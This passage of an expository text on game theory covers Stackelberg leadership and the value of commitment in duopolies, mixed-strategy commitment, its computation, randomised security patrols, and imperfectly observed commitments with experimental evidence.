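| Produces 41 instead of 40 | −1 | produces 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Charges 41 instead of 40 | −2 | charges 40.25 | 8.25 |

The leader would not gain by changing its quantity or price from the simultaneous-move equilibrium if its rival did not respond. Commitment is more valuable in the quantity game partly because the follower responds more strongly there.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proves that the follower in a symmetric duopoly game earns either more than the leader or less than it would under simultaneous choice. The result assumes that the game has a unique symmetric equilibrium, and that a player's payoff from a best reply either always rises or always falls as the other player's choice increases.

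In the price game, the follower earns more than the leader because a firm does better when its rival's price is higher. The follower is replying to a price of 42.9, while the leader faces a price of only 40.7, against which no firm can earn more than 3,229. In the quantity game, the leader raises its output, which hurts the follower, so the follower earns less than it would if both firms moved simultaneously.

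Whether firms choose prices or quantities does not by itself determine which case applies. Bulow and colleagues point out that quantities can also be strategic complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. The order of decisions also matters. In *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman analyse firms that first choose how much to produce and then compete on price. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is the Cournot one. A firm may therefore gain by committing to a large quantity even in a market where firms visibly compete on price.

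### When to look tough

Firms often cannot commit directly to a price or quantity, but they can make investments that change how they will want to compete later. Suppose firm 1 can buy a machine that earns it an extra 1 on every unit it sells, for example by turning waste into a by-product. Because each sale is worth more, the machine makes firm 1 compete more aggressively. The next table shows the machine's value to firm 1, before deducting its price, when firm 2 knows about the machine and when it does not.

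| | Value if firm 2 does not know | Value if firm 2 knows | Firm 2's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity game | 40.3 | 53.8 | produces less |
| Price game | 80.5 | 75.1 | charges less |

In the quantity game, firm 1 would pay up to a third more for a visible machine than for a hidden one. In the price game, it would prefer to hide the machine and should be less willing to buy one it cannot hide.

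In *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) classified such investments by whether they make a firm tougher or softer and by how its rival responds. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy* illustrates their categories with a company considering entering a market where it would face Sony.

| | Rival responds to toughness by softening (substitutes) | Rival responds to toughness with toughness (complements) |
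|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes the firm tough** | Top dog: invest more | Puppy dog: invest less |
| **Investment makes the firm soft** | Lean and hungry look: invest less | Fat cat: invest more |

The machine makes firm 1 a top dog in the quantity game and gives it a reason to act like a puppy dog in the price game. Advertising can make an incumbent a fat cat. An incumbent with many loyal customers is reluctant to cut its price, because it would earn less from all of them, so an entrant can charge more without provoking a price war. In notes on the article, Rasmusen (2001) points out that its advertising model depends crucially on an unstated assumption that later advertising cannot reach the customers the incumbent has already locked in.

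The table applies when the rival stays in the market. If the incumbent wants to keep the rival out, as in the entry game, it needs to reduce the entrant's total profit, and looking tough does this whether the products are substitutes or complements. In the advertising example, an incumbent would then advertise less so that it remained willing to cut its price. Bulow and colleagues say that earlier studies always emphasised excess capacity because they looked at the total profits of potential entrants rather than the marginal profits of established competitors.

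### Who gets to lead

So far, the order of moves has been taken as given. If firms can choose when to move, each wants to lead in the quantity game and follow in the price game. In *Leadership Games*, von Stengel suggests that this makes it hard to explain how symmetric firms would become leader and follower.

In one of Hamilton and Slutsky's (1990) two models of this choice, each firm first announces only whether it will move early or late, and must keep to that timing. In the quantity game, a firm does better by moving early whatever the other does. It gets 1,600 instead of 900 if the other is early, and 1,800 instead of 1,600 if the other is late. Both therefore move early and neither leads. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) finds that, with more general demand and cost functions, simultaneous choice predominates in quantity competition, although sequential choice is natural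 under some restrictive conditions. In the price game, each firm prefers the opposite timing to the other's, so one leads, but the model does not determine which.

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, a firm commits by choosing its quantity or price early, without knowing whether its rival is doing the same. A firm that waits sees any early choice before making its own choice. The quantity game then has three equilibria without randomisation. In two of them one firm leads with 60, and in the third both firms produce 40 early. Hamilton and Slutsky considered the third less plausible because committing to 40 never does better than waiting and sometimes does worse.

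Von Stackelberg thought theory could not generally settle which firm would win the lead, but he gave an example in which he expected the more modern firm to win. That firm had a lower unit cost and a higher fixed cost than its rival, and it would lose less if both tried to lead (487.50 against 593.75). In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1996) object that the same argument would favour the old-fashioned firm if the modern firm's fixed cost were much higher. In this example, raising that cost from 600 to anything above 706.25 would reverse the prediction.

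They instead use Harsanyi and Selten's concept of risk dominance, under which players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect settle on the less risky one. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 12 and firm 2's is still 0, and each firm can either commit to its leader quantity or wait.

| | Firm 1 (cost 12) | Firm 2 (cost 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if it leads | 1,152 | 2,178 |
| Profit if both wait | 1,024 | 1,936 |
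| Profit if it follows | 441 | 1,296 |
| Profit if both commit | −288 | 396 |
| Commits if it thinks the chance that its rival commits is below | 15% | 21% |

The low-cost firm can tolerate a greater chance of a clash, so the equilibrium in which it leads is less risky. This calculation ignores the other quantities the firms could choose, so it can give the wrong answer. The full analysis by van Damme and Hurkens gives the same result for quantities. For prices, the shortcut gives the high-cost firm as leader, but their full analysis again gives the low-cost firm. The high-cost firm therefore follows, which is the more attractive role in price competition, and if the cost difference is small, it earns more than its low-cost rival.

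The result for quantities depends on how many opportunities the firms have to commit. If they have one more, the low-cost firm can safely wait, because it expects to lead at the next opportunity. The high-cost firm therefore commits first to prevent this. A further opportunity reverses the roles again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this as a sign that the model with several commitment dates is not appropriate. In the price game, adding dates does not change who leads.

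Waiting may also let a firm learn more about demand. In a model by Sadanand and Sadanand, which van Damme and Hurkens describe, both firms in a quantity duopoly wait if demand is uncertain enough. If one large firm faces many small ones, the large firm commits and the small ones stay flexible, because no small firm could influence the market much by moving early.

Even a small cost of moving early, such as storing the goods, eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms are certain to produce 40 early. Simultaneous choice therefore looked fragile in theory, although it is common in laboratory duopolies. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, show that an equilibrium with random timing replaces the eliminated one. As the cost approaches zero, both firms become almost certain to move early and their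 quantities approach 40. The two equilibria with a definite leader also remain unless the cost exceeds the leader's gain of 200, in which case both firms wait. If moving early costs about 15.6, each firm in the random equilibrium moves early half the time and produces 45 when it does. Each earns about 1,503 on average, compared with 1,600 if neither could move early.

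## Committing to a randomised strategy, and what commitment is worth

The Stackelberg leader commits to a single quantity. A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy with probabilities that the follower knows, which is sometimes worth more than committing to any one action. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this with a small game. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

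| | Follower: L | Follower: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader earns 1 more from U than from D whatever the follower does, so a leader that cannot commit plays U. The follower replies with L and each gets 1. If the leader commits to D, the follower plays R and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to tossing a fair coin between U and D, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply. If the follower then plays R, the leader gets 3 from U or 2 from D, an average of 2.5.

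### Why the best mix leaves the follower indifferent

Suppose the leader plays D with probability *p*. The follower expects 1 − *p* from L and *p* from R, so it plays R once *p* reaches one half. The leader gets 3 − *p* when the follower plays R, so it wants the smallest *p* that keeps the follower playing R.

| Probability of D | Follower's payoff from L | From R | Follower plays | Leader gets |
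|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | L | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | L | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 2.5 after R, 0.5 after L |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | R | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | R | 2 |

The same reasoning applies to larger games. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from its actions against that reply, so it gains by shifting weight towards the better ones. It can keep gaining this way until it plays its best action for certain or any further shift would make the follower change its reply.

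The figure of 2.5 assumes that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. The assumption makes little difference here, because a leader that plays D with probability 0.51 makes R strictly better for the follower and still gets 2.49. Without the assumption, the leader can get as close to 2.5 as it likes but has no best mix, which is the open-set problem the incumbent faced when choosing how much to spend on equipment. The assumption matters more when two replies earn the follower the same amount whatever the leader does, because the leader then can't break the tie by adjusting its mix.

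The follower has to know the probabilities, but it must not see how the coin lands before it chooses. If it did, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 1.5, less than by committing to D. The leader also has to obey the coin. Whenever it lands on D, switching to U would earn the leader 1 more, and a follower who sees U afterwards cannot tell whether the leader cheated. (Only a long record would give it away: a fair coin produces U twenty times running about once in a million tries.)

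### Why leading cannot hurt in two-player games

In rock-paper-scissors, moving first hurts a leader who must announce a definite choice, but not one who can commit to any mixed strategy. In *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010), von Stengel and Zamir proved that when the leader in a two-player game can commit to any mixed strategy, its payoffs are at least as high as in both Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium (explained below). Where ties allow several payoffs, the theorem compares the whole range with and without leadership.

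The leader can commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to that, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

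| | Other driver: wait | Other driver: go |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: wait** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Leader: go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with probability one third. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting yields 4 on average and going yields 3.5. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going yields 7 and waiting yields 6. Both therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average.

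That average combines two cases. When the mediator tells the other driver to wait, the leader averages 6.5. When it tells the other driver to go, the leader gets 2. The leader can average 6.5 without the mediator by committing to wait or go with equal probability. The other driver then faces the same odds as when told to wait, so it waits. This method works in any two-player game, because for at least one of the follower's instructions, the leader's expected payoff must be no lower than the overall average. The result is only a lower limit on what the leader can achieve, and here it could get 7 by committing to go.

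With three or more players, most of these conclusions fail. Suppose a leader, an ally and an opponent each pick heads or tails. The leader and the ally win if they match each other and the opponent picks the other side. If a mediator tosses a coin and tells only the leader and the ally the result, they can win half the time. If the leader instead commits publicly to an even mix, the ally has to guess how the leader's coin will land, and they win only a quarter of the time. No other mix does better, because the opponent also sees any bias that would help the ally guess.

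The leader in this example still does no worse than in any Nash equilibrium, but even that is not guaranteed in general. If there are several followers, they play a game among themselves once the leader has committed, and that game may have more than one equilibrium. The leader's payoff then depends on which equilibrium they play.

### Finding the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006) showed how to compute the best mixed commitment in any two-player game with a payoff table:

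1. Choose one of the follower's actions, and consider only those mixes to which it is a best reply.
2. Among those mixes, find the one that earns the leader most when the follower takes that action.
3. Do the same for every other action of the follower, and keep the best result.

Let *xₐ* be the probability of the leader's action *a*, and let *u* and *v* be the leader's and follower's payoffs. For a given follower action *b*, the second step maximises Σ *xₐu*(*a*, *b*), subject to Σ *xₐv*(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *xₐv*(*a*, *b*′) for every alternative *b*′, with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1. Every expression is linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. In Conitzer's game, the programme for L gives the leader a payoff of 1 and the programme for R gives 2.5, so the leader chooses the even mix. Nobody knows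 a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game.

The task becomes NP-hard with three players, meaning no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. It is also NP-hard with a single follower whose payoffs the leader does not know. If the follower may be any of ten types, each with three possible actions, the leader would have to solve a linear programme for each of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of replies. In *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, Letchford (2013) found that for such games even a good approximation is in many cases infeasible to compute. For game trees, he gives fast algorithms for four cases, all without chance moves, and shows that relaxing their assumptions usually makes the problem NP-hard.

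A richer kind of commitment can be easier to compute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader promise payments that depend on the outcome and commit to a scheme for sending signals. With both, finding the best commitment takes polynomial time for any number of players. Signals would help the leader with the ally, because the ally could privately learn how the coin had landed and so win half the time again.

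Payments do not help the leader in Conitzer's game. If it plays U for certain, it has to pay the follower 1 to choose R, which leaves it with 2. If it plays D with a probability *p* below one half, it has to pay 1 − 2*p* and keeps 2 + *p*. Both amounts are less than the 2.5 it gets by playing D with probability one half and paying nothing.

### How much commitment can be worth

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) distinguish the benefit of committing to a single action, the benefit of committing to a mixed strategy, and how much the second adds to the first. They model these measures on the price of anarchy, a ratio that economists and computer scientists use to express how much selfish behaviour harms a group. In Conitzer's game, the three ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25.

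Such ratios have no upper limit, even when each player has only two actions. Suppose the leader's payoffs in the table were 0.01 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 0.99 in the bottom row, with the follower's payoffs unchanged. U would still be better for the leader against either reply, so the leader would get 0.01 without commitment. Committing to D would earn it 0.99, which is 99 times as much.

A large ratio need not mean a large gain, though. If the leader received an extra 10 in every cell of Conitzer's original game, nobody would behave differently, and the leader would still gain 1.5 from commitment. But its payoff would rise from 11 to 12.5 instead of from 1 to 2.5, so the ratio would fall from 2.5 to about 1.14.

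Commitment can benefit the leader even when it hardly changes the leader's behaviour, as in the example of the vendor who inspects customers for licence breaches. Suppose an inspection costs the vendor 1 if the customer is honest, undetected cheating costs it 10, and detected cheating costs it 6 in total. In equilibrium without commitment, the vendor inspects 10% of the time, as before, and the customer cheats 20% of the time, which keeps the vendor willing to randomise. The vendor loses 2 on average. If it can visibly commit to inspecting 10% of the time, or a fraction more, the customer complies and the vendor loses only about 0.1. Nearly all the gain comes from the customer's compliance, since the vendor no longer needs the prospect of catching cheating to make it inspect.

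Both sides may gain a lot when commitment removes a reason for distrust. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses a proposer who privately sees which policies are available and offers one to a responder, who can approve it or keep the status quo. In the paper's example, each of eight policies is worth a random amount *x*, averaging 1, to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The responder has a one in four chance of knowing what the proposed policy is worth to her.

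A responder who cannot evaluate the proposal has to worry that the proposer picked the policy with the highest *x* at her expense. In equilibrium he does that in only about 16% of cases, yet she approves just 17% of the proposals she cannot evaluate.

| | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Commits to propose only policies that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |
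| Lets chance pick the policy | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The proposer's payoff rises by about 55% even if he gives up all control over the choice, because the uninformed responder can then approve whatever policy comes up. According to Ali and colleagues, his best commitment is a lottery over policies designed so that she always accepts when uninformed. Like the coin in Conitzer's game, the lottery lets him favour himself some of the time without losing her agreement.

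### When commitment is worth nothing

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, committing to a mixed strategy has no value. The follower's best reply is also the worst one for the leader, so the leader's best choice is the mix with the highest worst-case payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this payoff equals the one the leader would get in equilibrium without commitment.

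Nathan Hancart's *The (No) Value of Commitment* gives a more general condition. Each possible commitment has a highest payoff for the leader, assuming that the follower, when indifferent, chooses the action the leader prefers. If the follower has finitely many actions and this highest payoff varies continuously around the best commitment, the leader gains nothing from being able to commit.

Conitzer's game fails the condition. The leader's payoff falls from 1 to nearly 0.5 as the probability of D rises towards one half, then jumps to 2.5. In another game, each player shows a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. The follower shows whichever side the leader shows less often, so the leader gets −0.2 if it shows heads 40% or 60% of the time, and 0 if it shows heads half the time. The best commitment again leaves the follower indifferent, but there is no jump,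 because the leader gets 0 whichever way the follower breaks the tie.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that if the payoff does not jump, then after any small change in the leader's commitment, at least one of the replies that gave the leader its best payoff is still a best reply for the follower. The change cannot be profitable against that reply, since otherwise the leader would have had a better commitment. Different changes may require different replies. In the coin game, heads makes showing more tails unprofitable, and tails makes showing more heads unprofitable. The second step uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some mixture of these replies, the even mixture in the coin game, makes every change unprofitable at once. Against that mixture, the leader would choose its commitment even without being bound to it.

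The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its benchmark is Nash equilibrium. The choice of benchmark matters in the entry game. An incumbent that commits to fighting for certain gets 5, and would still get 5 if it made the fight slightly less certain, so there is no jump and commitment should be worthless. It is worthless relative to Nash equilibrium, because the game already has a Nash equilibrium in which the entrant stays out. Commitment is worth 3 only once Selten's test has ruled out that equilibrium.

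The condition also does not establish that the players would reach the favourable equilibrium without commitment. In the junction game, the driver who commits to go gets 7, which is an equilibrium payoff even without commitment, but in the mixed equilibrium each driver gets only about 4.67. Commitment is then valuable because it settles which equilibrium is played. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) recounts that in 1991 Robert Rosenthal compared ordinary two-player games with versions in which one player first commits to a mixed strategy that the other learns. The even mix in the coin game is still an equilibrium outcome whichever player leads, but the outcome in which one driver goes and the other waits is not, because the waiting driver would go if able to commit first.

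### Randomised patrols

Security is the best-known application of mixed commitments. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, and an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. The attacker can learn any fixed routine and strike where there will be no guard. If the defender draws each day's patrol at random, the attacker can learn how often the guards cover each target, but not where they will be on the day of the attack.

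Suppose an airport has one dog team and two terminals. An attacker gains 4 at terminal A or 2 at terminal B if the team is at the other terminal, and loses 2 if the team is at the terminal attacked. The airport loses 10 if an attack succeeds at A and 5 if one succeeds at B.

| Chance that the team guards A | Attacker expects at A | Attacker expects at B | Attacker chooses | Airport's expected loss |
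|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | −2 | A | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | A | 5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | either | 4 at A, 3 at B |
| 61% | 0.34 | 0.44 | B | 3.05 |
| 100% | −2 | 2 | B | 5 |

Splitting the team's time evenly is no better than always guarding A, because the attacker values the terminals differently. The best patrol guards A just over 60% of the time. The attacker still attacks, but chooses the terminal where a successful attack does the airport less harm, and is less likely to succeed there than if the team always guarded A.

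Letchford lists several systems that apply this reasoning. Los Angeles International Airport has used one called ARMOR since 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The Federal Air Marshal Service adopted IRIS in 2009 to place marshals on international flights, and the Coast Guard began using PROTECT for patrols of the port of Boston in 2011. Two more were still under evaluation when he wrote: GUARDS, for airport security across the United States, and TRUSTS, for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles subway and light rail.

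Adoption shows that the agencies found the schedules usable, but not that the schedules deterred anyone. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that a decade without one would be weak evidence either way. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports a less direct test, in which a Coast Guard team assessed the port of Boston from an attacker's point of view before and after the system came into use, and judged that deterrence had improved. However, trained observers may not see the patrols as a real attacker would. Transit systems offer a stronger test because ticketless travel is common enough for inspectors to measure directly, although passengers who risk a fine are a poor proxy for terrorists.

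A defender may not know whether the attacker has watched the patrols. If the attacker has not, the two sides are in effect choosing at the same time, and the defender should play its Nash equilibrium strategy. In the airport example, the schedule is the same in both cases, with the team at A 60% of the time. In equilibrium the attacker picks A with probability one third and the airport loses about 3.33. It loses only about 3 to an attacker who has watched, so it is better off when attackers study its patrols.

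Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that this agreement holds for a broad class of security games. If a patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use the same schedule whether or not the attacker is watching. The result can fail if patrols have to cover targets in fixed bundles or if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In those cases, the defender has to judge how much the attacker has seen.

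## Commitments the other side sees imperfectly

The airport's best patrol schedule is the same whether or not the attacker has watched it, but for most leaders it matters whether the follower sees their choice. The quantity leader in the duopoly earns 1,800 if the follower sees its output before choosing, and only 1,600 if the two firms in effect choose at the same time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, claimed that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage.

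### Bagwell's example

Each player chooses S, which stands for its Stackelberg quantity, or C, for its Cournot quantity. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, and the follower always does better by matching the leader. If they choose at the same time, both play C and get 4 each. If the leader moves first and the follower sees its choice, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5.

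Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is correct 99% of the time. Can the leader play S with certainty in equilibrium?

1. In such an equilibrium the follower expects S.
2. If a C signal arrives, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong, since that happens 1% of the time. It therefore plays S after either signal.
3. The leader can then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, so this was not an equilibrium.

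An equilibrium in which both play C passes the same test. The follower plays C after either signal, so the leader gets 4 from C and 3 from S. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, and it is the same as when the players choose simultaneously. The argument would work equally well if the signal were wrong only once in a million times.

The result depends on every signal being possible after every action. If a C signal could arise only when the leader had played C, the follower could not dismiss it as an error. This is the case with perfect observation, which deters the leader from playing C.

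### An equilibrium that survives the noise

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

Suppose the leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower then sees a C signal either because the leader played S and the signal is wrong (probability 0.99 × 0.01) or because the leader played C and the signal is right (probability 0.01 × 0.99). These cases are equally likely, and the follower gains 1 by matching the leader in either, so it is indifferent between S and C. After an S signal, the follower is almost sure that the leader played S, so it plays S too.

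The leader must also be willing to mix. Playing C raises the leader's payoff by 1 directly but lowers it by 2 whenever it makes the follower switch from S to C, so the leader is indifferent if playing C makes the follower 50 percentage points less likely to play S. This happens if the follower answers a C signal with S about 49% of the time. The leader then gets about 4.99 from either action, just short of the 5 it would get with perfect observation.

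| Signal is right | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a C signal | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | never | 4.50 |
| 60% | never | never | 4.00 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed all the equilibria of this example and found that one with a high probability of S exists only if the signal is right at least 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. The lower range works because the follower can infer the opposite of what a usually wrong signal indicates. With a 99% signal there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader plays S only 1% of the time and gets about 4.01.

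### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens also offered a reason to expect the equilibrium that favours the leader. They combined parts of Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, which includes risk dominance, with parts of a later theory by Harsanyi, and the combined theory selects that equilibrium. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that Oechssler and Schlag reached the opposite result in 2000, when they studied how play develops as players learn or successful strategies spread. Almost all the processes Oechssler and Schlag considered led both players to choose C.

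In the mixed equilibrium with a 99% signal, the follower gets 2.01 on average, the same as if it ignored the signal and always played S. It therefore gains nothing by answering C signals with C about half the time, yet the leader is willing to play S only if the follower does this. If followers drifted towards ignoring the signal, leaders would do better to play C.

A follower that is less sure of the leader's move has more reason to use the signal. Suppose a leader that intends to play S plays C by mistake 2% of the time, while the signal is still wrong 1% of the time. After a C signal, the leader is about twice as likely to have played C as S, so the follower strictly prefers C. Intending to play S then earns the leader about 4.96, against 4.04 for intending to play C, so the leader keeps its advantage without either player choosing to randomise.

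Private information can have the same effect as mistakes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe a 1999 model by Maggi in which the leader knows something about itself that the follower does not, such as its unit cost. Leaders with different costs want to produce different amounts, so even a follower that knows the equilibrium can learn from a signal. Maggi found that when the noise is small, every equilibrium outcome is close to the one with perfect observation, except that leaders within some range of costs may all choose the same action.

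Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue from such cases that Bagwell's result is fragile, because it requires the follower to be completely certain what the leader will do without having seen it. They doubt that anyone is ever so certain in practice. They also say that the slightest uncertainty makes information useful to the follower. This is right if the follower can see the leader's action perfectly, but with a noisy signal, the uncertainty has to be large enough compared with the noise. If the leader in the last example made mistakes only 0.5% of the time, a C signal would still be more likely to be wrong than right, so the follower would ignore it and Bagwell's argument would apply again.

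### When looking costs something

Instead of receiving a noisy signal, the follower may have to pay for a perfect one. A firm might have to commission a study of its rival's capacity, for example. Várdy (2004) introduced this version of the problem in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it won't pay to observe it. The leader, knowing it won't be observed, chooses as if the moves were simultaneous and loses its advantage, however small the observation cost.

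Várdy also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the leader's full advantage if the cost of looking is low enough. In Bagwell's example, suppose looking costs 0.01. The leader plays S 99% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S. Looking raises the follower's payoff by 1 in the 1% of cases where the leader has played C, so the expected gain equals the cost. The leader gets 5 from playing S and also averages 5 from playing C, which yields 4 if the follower looks and 6 if not. This kind of equilibrium exists as long as looking costs less than 0.5. Above that, looking is never worthwhile, because a follower that guesses the leader's more likely action is wrong at most half the time.

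This escape requires the leader to randomise, and *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) shows that the leader may be unwilling to. It analyses contests, such as two pressure groups spending money to influence a law, in which each side can choose any level of effort. Whatever the chance that the follower looks, the leader has a single most profitable level of effort, so it will not randomise. The follower can work out that level, so it has no reason to pay to observe it. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) extends the result to standard quantity and price competition, and to the indirect commitments that Bulow and colleagues studied.

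The quantity duopoly shows how the commitment fails. A follower that expects the leader to produce 60 produces 30 without checking the leader's output, but the leader would then rather produce 45. A follower that expected 45 would produce 37.5, to which the leader's best reply is 41.25, and so on until both produce 40. The leader loses its whole gain of 200 from moving first, even if checking costs the follower only a cent.

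The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can pay to observe. Morgan and Várdy contrast contests with tournaments, in which chance affects how much a given effort achieves and the follower can observe the result. In a long jump, for example, the second competitor can see how far the first one jumped. Knowing exactly how hard the first competitor tried would not reveal the distance, so it is worth paying a little to find out. In their tournaments, commitment keeps its full value if the cost of observing is small.

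The result for quantities and prices also depends on players being fully rational. In a quantal-response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment regains its value when players behave this way, much as it did in Bagwell's example when the leader occasionally made mistakes.

### Followers who see everything or nothing

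A follower may sometimes see the leader's action perfectly and at other times see nothing, with no control over which happens. Rare failures of this kind do little harm. In Bagwell's example, suppose the follower sees the leader's choice with probability *p* and plays S when it sees nothing. The leader then gets 5 from S and 6 − 2*p* from C, so it keeps its full advantage if *p* is at least one half. In an example from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, where commitment is worth 7 instead of 6, the leader must be seen at least three quarters of the time to get the full 7, and it gains nothing if it is seen two thirds of the time or less.

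When the leader can choose any quantity, its advantage grows gradually. In the duopoly it produces 120/(3 − *p*):

| Chance that the follower sees the quantity | Leader produces | Follower produces | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 41.4 | 39.3 | 1,627 |
| 50% | 48 | 36 | 1,728 |
| 90% | 57.1 | 31.4 | 1,796 |
| 100% | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |

A leader whose quantity is seen only half the time still gets 128 of the possible 200. Unlike the followers in the other two cases, this follower cannot ignore what it sees or choose not to look. So a departure from the expected quantity has some chance of changing its response, even when it felt sure what the leader would do.

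### What people do

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin, using a game like his. The leader got 4.80 German marks if both played S and 3.20 if both played C. Three groups of 40 students, half of them leaders and half followers, played five rounds each, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The group with perfect signals used ordinary decision sheets. In the other groups, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and hid it in an envelope, and a chip drawn from an urn of 100 determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong choice on the outside. Followers replied before opening the envelope. Another 22 students played ten rounds with the noisiest signal.

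| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction did fairly well in the first round when the noise was substantial, but with experience leaders moved towards S, contrary to his prediction. They used their advantage most consistently when the signal was slightly unreliable rather than perfect. Huck and Müller suspect that the students with perfect signals got bored, and that drawing chips kept the others interested. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) covers four levels of signal quality and also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

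The leaders' choices are close to the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, and Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have been playing it. The followers' choices fit it less well. Huck and Müller could not reject the equilibrium using the last rounds, but those rounds produced only a handful of C signals. Most followers trusted the signal. Across all the noisy sessions, followers answered only 14 of the 102 C signals with S, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts about 40.

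Followers had good reason to trust the signal. In the ten-round session, two of the 11 leaders kept choosing C, explaining afterwards that S seemed riskier. That made a C signal about twice as likely to be right as wrong. If followers trust a signal that is wrong 10% of the time, a leader can expect 4.48 marks from S and 3.52 from C. Much the same happens when leaders make mistakes. A few play C, which makes the signal worth following, so the others gain by playing S.

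These leaders had only two actions to choose from, so they could not settle for a moderate advantage. Huck and Müller thought a wider choice might produce results between the two predictions. Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), in *Noisy leadership*, ran duopoly experiments in which followers saw the leader's quantity either perfectly or not at all. As the theory predicts, leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their quantities, but they did not exploit their position fully. Followers who saw the leader's quantity produced slightly more than their best reply, while those who saw nothing tried to predict it and replied optimally. Müller and colleagues suggest that followers considered equal quantities fair and punished leaders who visibly took more.

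Morgan and Várdy tested observation costs in a separate experiment published in 2004. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept the value of commitment when the cost of looking was low but lost it when the cost was high. The high-cost result does not favour either side, since a follower who finds looking too expensive will not look in any equilibrium. The low-cost result counts against the prediction that any cost destroys the leader's advantage.

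## Credibility when players do not know what has happened

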